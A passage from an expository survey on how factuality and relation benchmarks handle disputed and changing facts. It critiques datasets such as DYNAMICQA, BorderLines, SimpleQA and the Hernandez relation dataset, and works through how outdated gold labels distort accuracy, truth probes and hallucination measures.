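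Both sides of a dispute accept labels that are relative to a recogniser. For example, neither side denies that the United States recognised Guaidó on 1 February 2019. However, the dataset's builders can't score a bare answer such as "Maduro" until they decide whether to accept any recogniser's answer or require the model to name the recogniser.

### How Wikidata stores disputes

Wikidata's editors don't have to settle such questions. An item can have several statements for the same property, each with its own references, even if they contradict each other. Editors can also add the qualifiers "statement supported by" and "statement disputed by". They could store the Venezuelan dispute like this:

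(Venezuela, head of state, Nicolás Maduro) [start time: 2013, statement disputed by: United States]

(Venezuela, head of state, Juan Guaidó) [start time: 23 January 2019, end time: January 2023, statement supported by: United States]

If the answer depends on who is doing the recognising, neither statement should have deprecated rank, which is for values that were never correct. If only one man was president, the statement naming the other should be deprecated, but editors will disagree about which statement that is.

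If the statements for Maduro and Guaidó have the same rank, a truthy export, which has no qualifiers, contains a triple for each. These look the same as the two triples for Andorra's joint heads of state, or as triples for a past and a present office-holder. If Maduro's statement has preferred rank, the export contains only his triple, which is indistinguishable from one for an undisputed fact.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, kept only one triple for each subject and relation in a Wikidata download from April 2024 to filter out overlapping and contradictory knowledge. This rule also discards successive office-holders and all but one object of a multi-valued relation. Because their dataset is about conflicting knowledge, they then had to create conflicts artificially, using three methods that don't produce real disputes. For misinformation, they replaced the object of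 a triple with another of the same type. For temporal conflicts, they gave the replacement a future date, as in the claim that Elon Musk is the CEO of Google in 2035. For semantic conflicts, they gave the subject a new description, as if it were someone else with the same name.

### Disputed facts in DYNAMICQA

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, looked for disputes in Wikipedia's edit history to find out whether a model is harder to correct about a fact when its training text contains competing answers. Their dataset has 5,689 questions in three classes. Each question has two passages that support different answers, which makes 11,378 instances.

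The static and temporal classes come from PopQA, a collection of about 14,000 questions based on Wikidata triples, and are separated by the number of edits to each question's subject and relation on Wikidata. The 2,495 questions with more than one edit form the temporal class, and a random sample of 2,500 with no edits forms the static class. An edit may only correct an error, so the count doesn't show that a fact changed. A 2026 re-run of the study criticises this weakness. Each question has two passages. The first comes from Wikipedia and contains the stored answer, and the second is a copy with the answer replaced by a similar entity.

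To find disputed facts, Marjanović and colleagues searched the edit histories of articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues for edits that the next editor had fully reversed. If the two versions differed by a single substitution, the team used the two wordings as rival answers. They dropped every case involving an anonymous editor to exclude vandalism, and used an automatic similarity check to remove near-synonyms. A language model then wrote a question for each remaining pair. Two people checked each item, and a third resolved disagreements. This left 694 questions.

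The checkers' agreement was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their guidelines required them to discard synonyms and alternative spellings but keep pairs such as "Danish" and "Scandinavian". Under Yang and colleagues' rules, such a pair is a granularity conflict, since a Danish person is also Scandinavian. The disputed class may therefore contain disagreements over wording as well as contested facts.

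#### Semantic entropy and coherent persuasion

Marjanović and colleagues used semantic entropy, an existing measure of uncertainty, to estimate how much a model's stored answers conflict. They had the model answer each question ten times with some randomness and grouped the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. They give the formula as

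SE(x) ≈ −(1/V) Σ_v log p(g_v | x)

where x is the input, V is the number of groups, and p(g_v | x) is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in group v.

This formula gives every group the same weight, however improbable. Two groups with probabilities of 0.5 each give 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, even though the model is much more certain in the second case. Ten samples will often miss a rare answer, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The scale is also hard to interpret. Ten equally likely groups whose probabilities sum to 1 would give about 2.3, but the reported averages are between 10 and 19, so they must largely reflect how improbable each sampled answer is. A high value is therefore weak evidence that the model has several competing answers.

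The coherent persuasion score, which the paper introduces, measures how much a passage c shifts the model's answers:

CP(c) = (1 / (R × U)) Σ_r Σ_u KL(p_r, p_u)

R is the number of answer groups without the passage, and U is the number with it. For each group, p is the model's average probability distribution over tokens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The score compares every group without the passage to every group with it and averages the results.

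A simpler measure counts changed answers. A model is "persuaded" if it gives the passage's answer only after reading the passage, and "stubborn" if it repeats its original, different answer. Each cell below gives the results for Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2, in that order. All three are seven-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old.

| Measure | Static | Temporal | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
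| Semantic entropy, no passage | 17.7 / 11.5 / 10.4 | 17.4 / 11.7 / 11.1 | 19.0 / 12.4 / 10.4 |
| Coherent persuasion score | 6.9 / 5.9 / 4.2 | 6.6 / 5.6 / 4.0 | 5.6 / 4.1 / 3.4 |
| Persuaded (%) | 78 / 71 / 61 | 61 / 52 / 45 | 64 / 63 / 60 |
| Stubborn (%) | 6.2 / 5.4 / 6.9 | 9.4 / 7.0 / 7.5 | 9.4 / 6.5 / 7.4 |

#### Are disputed facts harder to correct?

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models show more internal conflict over temporal and disputed facts than over static ones, and that passages are less effective at updating those facts. For disputed facts, the entropy results support the claim about conflict in Llama-2 and Mistral but not in Qwen2. The claim about passages has better support, since the persuasion score is lowest for disputed facts in all three models. But the models adopted the passage's answer more often for disputed facts than for temporal ones, and Qwen2 adopted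 it almost as often for disputed facts as for static ones.

Before reading the passage, the models assigned the target answer a lower probability for disputed questions than for static ones, so on average that probability had further to rise. This counts against one possible explanation, which is that a small shift is enough when a model already gives two answers similar probabilities.

The classes also differ in ways unrelated to disputes. Static questions come from Wikidata triples, and half of their passages contain an artificial substitution. A language model generated the disputed questions, and Wikipedia editors supplied both answers to each. Without a passage, the three models answered only 9% to 13% of the static questions correctly. In many cases, the passage may have filled a gap in the model's knowledge, which is easier than changing an answer it already had. Marjanović and colleagues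 report no accuracy without a passage for disputed questions, because they had no single answer to score against.

For temporal facts, the number of edits had a correlation of −0.27 with Llama-2's persuasion score, while semantic entropy had almost none (0.003). The main analysis doesn't include a similar test for disputed facts, so it doesn't show whether models are harder to persuade about facts that editors dispute more often.

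### Territorial disputes in different languages

In a territorial dispute, the parties behind each answer are known, whereas Wikipedia's edit history seldom shows them. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) presents BorderLines, a dataset of 251 disputed territories taken from Wikipedia's list of such disputes in May 2023. The dataset lists the claimants of each territory. For 161 territories it also lists a controller, the country with official authority there, and for the other 90 the controller is "Unknown". A typical question is whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. Each question appears in English and in the main language of each claimant, for a total of 726 questions in 49 languages.

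Li and colleagues scored GPT-4 by how often it named the recorded controller. It did so for 79.5% of the questions in English, compared with 43.5% for random choice. It reached 76.9% in the controller's own language and 63.2% in the languages of the other claimants. Their measure of geopolitical bias is the relative difference between these last two figures:

Δ = (76.9 − 63.2) / 63.2 ≈ 22%

They also compared answers across languages, which requires no gold label. GPT-4's answers agreed in 70.8% of these comparisons, and in 65.6% of those about territories without a recorded controller.

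For Crimea, GPT-4 answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, adding both times that other countries don't recognise the annexation. It answered "Ukraine" in both languages when told to speak as a UN peacekeeper and follow the internationally recognised status. Over the whole dataset, the peacekeeper role reduced the bias to 10.2%, while the role of a claimant country's citizen raised it to 33.8%.

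Using the controller as the gold label assumes that each territory has one right answer, determined by who controls it. But Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 which country *owns* the territory. In the peacekeeper role, it could lose points for following its instructions, because the controller may not be the internationally recognised owner. They also told it to avoid answering "Unknown", although the dataset records that answer for 90 territories. The scores count only the country GPT-4 chose, not its remarks about non-recognition. Comparing a model's answers across languages avoids these problems, but a model that always takes the same side would get a perfect score.

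The labels also depend on the date of the Wikipedia page. Li and colleagues compared their version with one from August 2021 and found 181 territories in both. For 21 of them, one version names a controller and the other has "Unknown". In each case, a Wikipedia editor's decision caused the difference. New disputes can also arise, as when Russia's invasion in February 2022 added five Ukrainian regions, including Donetsk and Kherson.

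### Later studies of disputed territory

*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) separates the effect of the question's language from that of the model's country of origin. For factual questions, language influenced the answers more. Origin mattered more for East Asian disputes, such as the one between South Korea and Japan over the islets called Dokdo or Takeshima, especially when the model's home country was involved. Comparing answers across languages can miss bias related to the model's origin.

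*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests 17 models with ten prompts about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and English, and reports that 15 took inconsistent stances in the two languages. GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o Mini had perfect scores in both languages, while the Chinese model Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both. The scoring treats one position on Taiwan as correct, so the results reflect both whether a model changes its answer with the language and whether it shares the benchmark's position.

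In their 2026 study of state media, Li and colleagues used BorderLines to test how a model's answers change when it can look things up. They collected 118 million articles from the state media of 136 countries and gave four models relevant articles with each question. In one condition, the articles came only from the country matching the question's language, so a question in Russian, for example, came only with articles from Russian outlets. In this condition, the bias measure exceeded 100% for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R when they were given English-language articles, which governments aim at foreign readers. Pooling the articles of all claimants made the answers more consistent across languages.

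Articles from state media lowered agreement with the recorded controllers in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, whereas Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of factuality, but the recorded controllers come from Wikipedia, so models given Wikipedia articles have an advantage. The shift towards a country's own claims is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on who is right. The four models, which include GPT-4o, are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

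### What a true/false probe can detect

All these studies measure a model's outputs. Probes for truth use its internal representations instead, but they usually learn from statements labelled true or false, so someone has to label "Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as one or the other before it can be used for training. A probe with only these two labels also has to assign one of them to every new statement, even a disputed one.

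Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a third label, "neither". They define it by how much support a model's knowledge K gives to a statement φ and to its negation ¬φ:

- true, if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false, if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither, if both values are below their thresholds

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a probe that examines every token of a statement, since the relevant signal may not reach the last one. The probe has three linear classifiers, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and converts their outputs into probabilities. In 16 models, they found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from those for "true" and "false".

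They list contested claims among the statements with too little support either way, but their examples of this "neither" class are about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, add statements from fiction, such as one that puts Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. They define their "neither" statements as fictional or synthetic, which excludes real disputes.

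Dies and colleagues tested how stable a model's judgements are when some "neither" statements count as true. In one version they retrained the probe with the changed labels, and in the other they put 100 of the statements in the prompt. They counted how many real truths the probe or the model no longer accepted. Invented statements generally caused more real truths to be rejected than fictional ones did, and in the prompt version more than half were often rejected. This difference suggests that familiarity matters, even though both kinds of statement are labelled "neither".

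Such a probe can give disputed facts the same label as unknown ones. A model's training data contains nothing about Staakess but a great deal about Crimea, most of it in favour of one claim or another. If both thresholds are 0.7, support of 0.1 for a statement and 0.1 for its negation gives "neither", and so does support of 0.5 for each, although the first case reflects missing information and the second reflects conflicting information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject the assumption that the two values must sum to 1, so support of 0.8 for each is conceivable, and their definition would then make the statement both true and false. In the 1970s, the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a logic with a separate value for this case, "both", alongside true, false and neither.

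A probe of this kind might label "Crimea is part of Russia" as "neither" because the claim is disputed, or because of unfamiliar wording or some other property it shares with invented statements. A better test would train the probe to distinguish well-known disputes from undisputed statements about equally well-known places, so that it couldn't rely on familiarity.

Yang and colleagues trained probes on six types of conflict between passages in the prompt. For most types, the probes distinguished conflicting passages from consistent ones with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and later layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For perspective conflicts, they made the consistent version by deleting the passages on the opposing side, so a probe could have relied on its shorter length. Even without this flaw, the result would show that a model represents disagreements in its prompt, which is different from having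 stored them during training.

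## What a single stored answer gets wrong about a model

Suppose a dataset contains the triple (Germany, head of state, Joachim Gauck), taken from data downloaded in 2016. A model trained on text up to 2025 is marked wrong for correctly answering "Frank-Walter Steinmeier", while an older model that answers "Joachim Gauck" gets full credit.

Replacing the label with Steinmeier corrects both marks, but the scoring still treats outdated answers the same as ones that were never true. A model that answers "Christian Wulff" has learned an outdated fact, yet it is marked wrong just like a model that answers "Angela Merkel", who was chancellor, never head of state.

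| Model's answer | Outdated label | Current label |
|---|---|---|
| Current holder (Steinmeier) | wrong, although correct | right |
| Previous holder, named in the old label (Gauck) | right, although outdated | wrong, like a made-up answer |
| Earlier holder (Wulff) | wrong, like a made-up answer | wrong, like a made-up answer |
| Never a holder (Merkel) | wrong | wrong |
| Other side of a dispute (Guaidó, if the label is Maduro) | wrong, although some informed parties assert it | wrong, although some informed parties assert it |

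Whether a label is outdated also depends on the purpose of the test. Testing whether a chatbot gives true answers requires labels that are correct today, but studying how a model stores facts requires labels that match the model's effective cutoff. For such a study, a label can also be too new. Hernandez and colleagues used their 2023 dataset with GPT-J, a model from 2021, and Rohweder and colleagues used it with OLMo-3-7B, a model from 2025. If a company changed its chief executive in 2022 and the dataset names the successor, GPT-J is marked wrong for giving the name that was correct at its cutoff. If the company changed its chief executive again in 2024, the same label may be too old for OLMo.

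### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 facts, 20 of which have changed since the builders stored the labels. A model answers 64 of the 80 unchanged facts correctly. For the 20 changed facts, it gives the new answer 12 times, the old answer 6 times and a made-up answer twice.

| Fact and answer | Number | By the old label | By the current truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, correct answer | 64 | right | right |
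| Unchanged, wrong answer | 16 | wrong | wrong |
| Changed, new answer | 12 | wrong | right |
| Changed, old answer | 6 | right | wrong |
| Changed, made-up answer | 2 | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | | **70%** | **76%** |

The old labels produce 30 errors, and 12 of these are correct answers. They also give credit for 6 outdated answers. Accuracy is therefore off by only six points although 18 of the 100 marks are wrong, because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. In general,

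measured accuracy − true accuracy = c × (o − n)

where c is the share of facts that have changed, and o and n are the shares of those facts for which the model gives the old and the new answer. Here this is 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.06. The share of wrong marks is c × (o + n), or 0.18. If a model gave the old and the new answer equally often, its accuracy would look perfectly accurate even though many of the marks behind it were wrong.

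The error can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose a second model has an earlier training cutoff and does as well as the first on the unchanged facts. On the changed facts, it gives the old answer 15 times and the new one 3 times. It then scores nine points higher than the first model by the old labels (79%) but nine points lower by the current answers (67%).

Updating the labels corrects the measured accuracy but doesn't separate outdated answers from made-up ones. The first model still gives 8 wrong answers about changed facts, and 6 of them used to be true. Counting every wrong answer as a hallucination would group these 6 with the 2 that the model made up.

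### Early estimates from SituatedQA

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) estimates how many questions in existing benchmarks have answers that depend on the date or place. Crowdworkers judged about 9,000 questions from four datasets, and a question counted as time-dependent if at least two workers said its answer changes over time. Zhang and Choi estimated that roughly 16.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, have answers that depend on time or place.

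Workers labelled 11% of the questions in Natural Questions as time-dependent when the answer was in a Wikipedia paragraph, but 42% when it was in a table. The shares were 14% for MS MARCO, 24% for the English part of TyDi QA and 30% for WebQuestions. Some judgements required specialist knowledge. For example, a worker has to know Kazakhstan's history to say whether the answer to a question about its capital can differ between dates.

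Zhang and Choi collected current and previous answers for time-dependent questions from Natural Questions. Of 476 test questions, 209 (44%) received a new answer between 2018 and February 2021. That figure is too high for the benchmark as a whole, because they deliberately included many questions with answers in tables.

With labels updated to February 2021, BART-large, a model that answers from its parameters alone, scored 28.8% on the stable questions and 5.3% on the updated ones. A second system searches Wikipedia and extracts an answer from the passages it finds. It scored 7.2% on the updated questions with a Wikipedia copy from December 2018. With a copy from February 2021, it scored 26.6% on the stable questions but only 11.5% on the updated ones, even though its top 50 search results contained the current answer for 60% of the updated questions. Training on newer answers raised its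 score on the updated questions to 17.2%. The system was originally trained on labels collected around 2018, which suggests that outdated labels can do harm in training as well as in testing.

An answer can differ from the stored one even when the fact hasn't changed. For questions where the dates overlapped, Zhang and Choi's answers exactly matched the original Natural Questions answers only about 40% of the time. They examined 50 mismatches and attributed 70% of them to ambiguous questions or different forms of the same answer, such as "Chamberlain, Wilt" and "Wilt Chamberlain". They attributed another 18% to inconsistencies in Natural Questions and 12% to their own annotation errors.

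### Five ageing benchmarks

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measured how outdated the labels of five popular factuality benchmarks had become by July 2025. All five store fixed answers without validity intervals, though none is a relation dataset.

The language model Qwen2.5-14B first picked out the time-sensitive questions, which have a verifiable answer that can change. It classified each question three times, and the majority result was used. On 150 questions that people had also labelled, it found every time-sensitive one, but about one in six of the questions it flagged was not time-sensitive. An automatic search on 18 and 19 July 2025 then looked for the current answer to each flagged question, starting with Wikipedia and continuing with up to 15 Google searches. Finally, a language model judged whether the stored label, the current answer and the answers of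 eight tested models agreed.

The measure of ageing is the share of time-sensitive questions whose label differs from the current answer. The last column below gives a range that is not from the paper but is compatible with its scores for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Benchmark | Released | Questions | Time-sensitive (%) | Outdated share of these, as reported (%) | Range implied by GPT-4o-mini's scores (%) |
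|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.22 | 37.05 | 32–68 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.76 | 63.78 | 30–39 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.19 | 24.19 | 35–87 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.58 | 36.88 | 31–72 |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.15 | 28.26 | 29–82 |

The figure for outdated labels in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, can't be right. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions, including 17.1% where it didn't match the label. It matched both on the remaining 60.7%, so at most 39.3% of the labels can be outdated. At least 29.8% are outdated, because the model matched only the current answer on 17.1% of the questions and only the label on 12.7%.

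The same calculation shows that the figure for Natural Questions is too low. GPT-4o-mini matched exactly one of the two answers on 35.1% of the time-sensitive questions, so the two answers must differ on at least that many. The automatic judge agreed with people 97% of the time, so its errors could explain the one-point discrepancy for SelfAware but probably not these larger ones. The reported shares for BoolQ and Natural Questions match, to two decimals, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current facts on the same benchmarks, so someone may have copied the wrong numbers into the table.

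Jiang and colleagues cite BoolQ as evidence that older benchmarks are more outdated. Without BoolQ, the pattern disappears, since TruthfulQA (2022) has nearly the same share of labels flagged as outdated as TriviaQA (2017). Even the consistent figures may be too high, because people who checked 105 search results accepted only 89.5% of them, and a wrong search result will usually look like an outdated label. The shares are best read as how often the label and the search disagree, and much of that disagreement is due to real change.

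#### How models fare against the old labels

Jiang and colleagues also counted the answers that match the current fact but are marked wrong because the label is out of date. This happens on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the benchmark, and on 9% to 11% for Llama-3.2-3B, a much weaker model. A model has to know the new answer to lose a point this way, so the better-informed model loses more.

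The reversal in the worked example also occurs in BoolQ. On its time-sensitive questions, Llama-3.1-8B matched 70.0% of the labels and Qwen2.5-14B matched 59.1%. Against current facts, Qwen scored higher, with 63.8% to Llama's 57.6%.

In 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the model agreed with current facts more often than with the labels. Including outdated information in the test can reverse this and make outdated labels look accurate. Each BoolQ question comes with a Wikipedia passage, which the main comparison left out. GPT-4o-mini scored 4.4 points higher against current facts than against the labels without the passage, but 14.9 points lower with it.

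All the models tested date from 2023 and 2024. None has more than 14 billion parameters, except possibly GPT-4o-mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. A model trained on text from 2026 would presumably give more answers that reflect the changes, and so lose more points against the same labels.

### Truth probes trained on a snapshot

Wrong labels can do more damage to a probe than to a test of outputs, because the probe is trained on them. To train a truth probe on the 100 invented facts, a researcher could write two statements for each fact: one with the stored object, labelled true, and one with a random wrong object, labelled false. The probe would then be trained on 20 statements that are labelled true but are now false.

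Suppose the model's activations contain one direction that separates statements that are true today from all others, and another that separates statements that were true on the download date. The first direction classifies 180 of the 200 statements (90%) as labelled, and the second classifies all 200 as labelled. A researcher who picks the most accurate layer or direction will choose the second and call it truth, although "agreement with a snapshot" would be a better name. Testing on the 80 unchanged facts can't expose the mistake, because both directions classify them identically.

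The better-scoring direction could reflect how often the training text made each claim, rather than anything to do with dates. More text names someone who held an office for ten years as its holder than names a successor who took over last month. Telling these possibilities apart requires statements about facts that changed on known dates.

Outdated labels can also make a model's output seem to contradict its internal state. For 12 of the changed facts, the invented model writes the new answer. A probe that classifies the old statement as false agrees with that output, but both count as errors under the labels. If the probe has instead learned the snapshot, it classifies the old statement as true while the model writes the new answer. The model can then appear to represent one answer internally and write another, when the disagreement may come from the probe's training labels.

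### Keeping only the facts a model gets right

Researchers who study how a model retrieves facts often discard the facts it doesn't know, since there is no correct retrieval to explain. They identify these by comparing the model's answers with the gold labels. In the worked example, this filter keeps 70 of the 100 facts. It removes 14 of the 20 changed facts, including all 12 for which the model gives the current answer. The 6 that remain are those for which the model's answer is out of date. Changed facts fall from 20% of the dataset to under 9%, and nothing in the filtered data shows that the remaining 6 have changed.

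Hernandez and colleagues evaluate each model only on triples for which it produces the stored object when prompted, which reduces the 9,696 factual examples to 4,652 for GPT-J. They measure faithfulness by comparing the affine map's output with the model's own output, not with the label. The model's output matches the label on all the filtered facts, so this choice makes no practical difference there. An outdated label therefore can't directly make a faithful map look unfaithful, but it can affect which facts the study includes.

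This could substantially affect the chief-executive relation. It has 298 examples, of which GPT-J answered about 90 correctly on average with eight worked examples in the prompt (the main text gives 69). The older GPT-2 XL answered about 15 correctly, and LLaMA-13B about 155. If a company had changed its chief executive and a model named the one not in the dataset, that company was excluded for that model. A comparison between models therefore uses different companies for each, and part of the difference may come from the models' training cutoffs.

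Most of the excluded facts were probably ones GPT-J hadn't learned, rather than ones that had changed. When asked for a person's father, which doesn't change, it answered correctly for only about 206 of 991 people, a smaller share than for chief executives. The filter excludes a fact whether the model's answer is wrong or newer than the label, so the number of excluded facts doesn't show how many labels were outdated.

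Six of the factual relations came from Wikidata and the rest from CounterFact, a 2022 dataset for testing methods that edit facts in models. A researcher who wants to know how many exclusions are due to changes has to check each company against an outside source.

Rohweder and colleagues avoid the filter when they measure faithfulness, scoring every subject in a relation regardless of its label. The stored objects still appear in the prompt's eight worked examples. If one of these names a former chief executive, the prompt contains an outdated fact, which might push the model towards older answers.

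The study also uses the stored objects to check how readily a model mentions a fact. The model writes freely about a subject, and the check looks for a distinctive word from the stored object. For company headquarters, it found such a word in 23% of cases. If a company has moved and the model writes only about the new city, the check counts this as a failure to mention the headquarters. Outdated labels can therefore affect this measurement even when they don't affect another in the same study.

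### When a correct answer counts as a hallucination

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the Hernandez dataset to test whether models invent answers more readily for some relations than for others. They suspected that when an affine map fits a relation well, a model can easily produce a plausible object even for a subject it has never seen.

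Lu and colleagues avoid gold labels in their main experiment by inventing 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, such as a company called Dalete Systems. They asked four models with seven or eight billion parameters about these subjects. The right response is to decline, so any specific answer is a hallucination whatever the date. The models hallucinated more often on relations that an affine map fits well, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 across the four models. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata ruled out matches with real subjects for 2,995 of the 3,000 questions, so chance matches can't explain the result.

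A second experiment uses real subjects and does depend on stored answers. An automatic judge compares each response with the gold label and marks it as correct, a refusal or a hallucination. According to a footnote, an answer marked as a hallucination may be a valid alternative or time-dependent answer. The limitations section says this is especially likely for the occupation and chief executive relations. The judge can therefore mark a response as a hallucination even when it gives a company's current chief executive.

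How much a single stored answer matters depends on the finding. The chief-executive relation is among the less linear ones, scoring 0.62 in one of the paper's examples, compared with 0.94 for the country of a landmark. Lu and colleagues report that models answer more accurately on more linear relations. If some correct answers about chief executives count as errors, measured accuracy falls for a less linear relation, and the link between linearity and accuracy looks stronger than it is.

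By contrast, outdated labels weaken the finding that hallucinations about more linear relations are more often plausible (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). An answer is plausible if it names a real thing of the right kind, even if it is wrong. A judge with web search would therefore accept a real current chief executive whom an outdated label marks as wrong. Such answers raise the plausibility rate among the least linear relations, so outdated labels are unlikely to have produced the correlation. A further check of whether the named values are publicly attested, which didn't use the gold labels, found the same pattern in all four models.

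The labels also affect the measure of linearity itself. Lu and colleagues fit an affine map on three quarters of a relation's triples and test it on the rest. The score is

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

where s is the vector for the subject, o is the vector for the stored object, ô is the map's prediction, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Unlike faithfulness, this score compares the map with the dataset's answer, not the model's. If a model associates a company with its new chief executive, a map that correctly captures this association gets a low score for missing the old one.

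### Do a few wrong labels matter?

One can reply that most facts in these datasets don't change, so a few outdated labels can't affect the conclusions much. For average accuracy on a large benchmark, the figures of Jiang and colleagues largely support this. They correct a model's overall accuracy with

adjusted accuracy = original accuracy + gap × share of time-sensitive questions

where the gap is the model's accuracy against current facts minus its agreement with the labels, both measured on the time-sensitive questions. This is the earlier formula for the accuracy error in another form. For GPT-4o-mini, the correction is 0.2 points on TriviaQA, 0.6 on BoolQ, 1.3 on Natural Questions, 1.7 on SelfAware and 3.1 on TruthfulQA. Many comparisons between models wouldn't change with corrections of this size.

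Correcting a few labels matters more once models are nearly perfect. According to the reported shares, about 7% of TruthfulQA's labels are outdated, so a model that gave only current, correct answers would score about 93%. A researcher who collected its apparent errors to study why models hallucinate would have only correct answers marked wrong by outdated labels.

Outdated answers are also more likely to distort results in relation datasets, because changeable facts are concentrated in a few relations and researchers often report results for each relation. Chief executives and company headquarters account for 972 of the 9,696 factual examples in the Hernandez dataset, or 10%. Adding people's occupations and athletes' playing positions raises the share to 28%, although many of those people are dead or retired, so their answers can no longer change. If one company in ten replaced its chief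 executive each year, 27% of the labels for that relation would be outdated after three years. This would hardly affect an average over all 26 factual relations, but it could badly distort the result for chief executives.

The reply therefore works for some of the conclusions researchers draw from the dataset. For example, the finding that an affine map reproduces most of GPT-J's answers about capitals doesn't depend on who runs which company.

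The reply fails for studies that compare changeable facts with fixed ones, because all the outdated labels are on the changeable side. In the worked example, the model gets 80% of the unchanged facts right. It gets 60% of the changed facts right by the current truth but only 30% by the old labels, so using the old labels increases the measured difference from 20 points to 50.

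## Datasets that exclude, date or track changing facts

Dataset builders can deal with changing facts in four ways. They can leave such facts out, put a date in each question, store the whole holder timeline, or use the answer that was correct at the tested model's cutoff. The choice affects the gold label, as the head coach of the football club Real Madrid shows. The post often changed hands, and two men held it twice:

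| Head coach | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Carlo Ancelotti | June 2013 | May 2015 |
| Rafael Benítez | June 2015 | January 2016 |
| Zinedine Zidane | January 2016 | May 2018 |
| Julen Lopetegui | June 2018 | October 2018 |
| Santiago Solari | October 2018 | March 2019 |
| Zinedine Zidane | March 2019 | May 2021 |
| Carlo Ancelotti | June 2021 | May 2025 |

### Leaving out facts that change

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI, has an explicit rule against answers that change. The question writers had to word each question so that its answer would stay the same (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). For example, they could ask who Meredith's partner is in season 13 of the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, but not just who her partner is. They also couldn't add "as of 2023", which Wei and colleagues thought would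 make the questions contrived.

SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers can change, but it allows questions about relations that change over time if the answer is fixed. For example, it would exclude "Who is Real Madrid's head coach?" but accept "Who was Real Madrid's head coach in the 2018 Champions League final?", whose answer will always be Zidane.

A language model screened the draft questions for answers that could change. A second person then answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues dropped the question if this person gave a different answer or said the answer wouldn't stay the same. A third person answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and Wei and colleagues estimate from the disagreements that about 3% of the dataset is faulty. Some of the faults are disputes between sources, which a rule against changing answers doesn't remove. For example, two reputable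 websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

The rule also affects what the questions are about. Dates make up 33% of SimpleQA's answers, people 24%, numbers 15% and places 10%. The date of a past event is an easy choice for a question writer who needs an answer that can't change.

Builders of relation datasets usually exclude whole relations, which narrows the content even more. Excluding those that can change would leave only eight of the 28 LAMA relations sorted earlier. Most of these eight concern places of birth, death and founding, or languages and countries of origin. Authorship would also qualify. Findings from such a dataset may not apply to offices and jobs, and the dataset can't show how models handle change. Fierro and colleagues built MULAN to compare changeable facts with fixed ones.

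Builders also have to decide which facts count as changeable. Jiang and colleagues' instructions for finding time-sensitive questions include any question whose verifiable answer can change through events, leadership, scientific progress or new data. Even a question about a capital city meets this definition. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) instead sorts answers into three classes: those that never change, those that typically change over several years (up to ten), and those that typically change within a year. Head coaches don't fit neatly into any of these classes because their tenures vary widely. Real Madrid changed coach three times in the ten months from May 2018, while Arsenal kept Arsène Wenger from 1996 to 2018.

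#### Unambiguous relations can still change

Researchers often choose relations because the answers are easy to score, which does not ensure that the answers are stable. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) selected four of 24 relations from EntityQuestions, a collection of questions based on Wikidata triples: author, manufacturer, spouse and record label. They wanted relations whose answers are hard to guess and have only one level of detail. They excluded birthplace because a correct answer could name a city, a region or a country.

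This selection rejects a relation that can't change but keeps spouse and record label, which can change and together supply about half of the roughly 1,700 test questions. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions with more than one stored answer. This excludes some people who remarried, but if only one spouse is stored, that may be a former spouse. Head coach, which can also change, would meet both of their selection criteria, since there are thousands of possible names and a person's name can't be given at different levels of detail.

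Outdated labels could matter for *Inside-Out*, which investigates whether models know more than they express. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had a judge model compare them with the stored answer. They then measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. On average, scores from a probe did 40% better, in relative terms, than the best scores based on the model's output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the stored answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

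Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as hidden knowledge. But if the stored answer is a former spouse, a model with newer information may correctly name the new spouse instead. The judge marks that answer as wrong, while the probe may still detect the old marriage. Comparing the spouse and author relations would help show how often this happens, because a book's author doesn't change.

### Putting a year in the question

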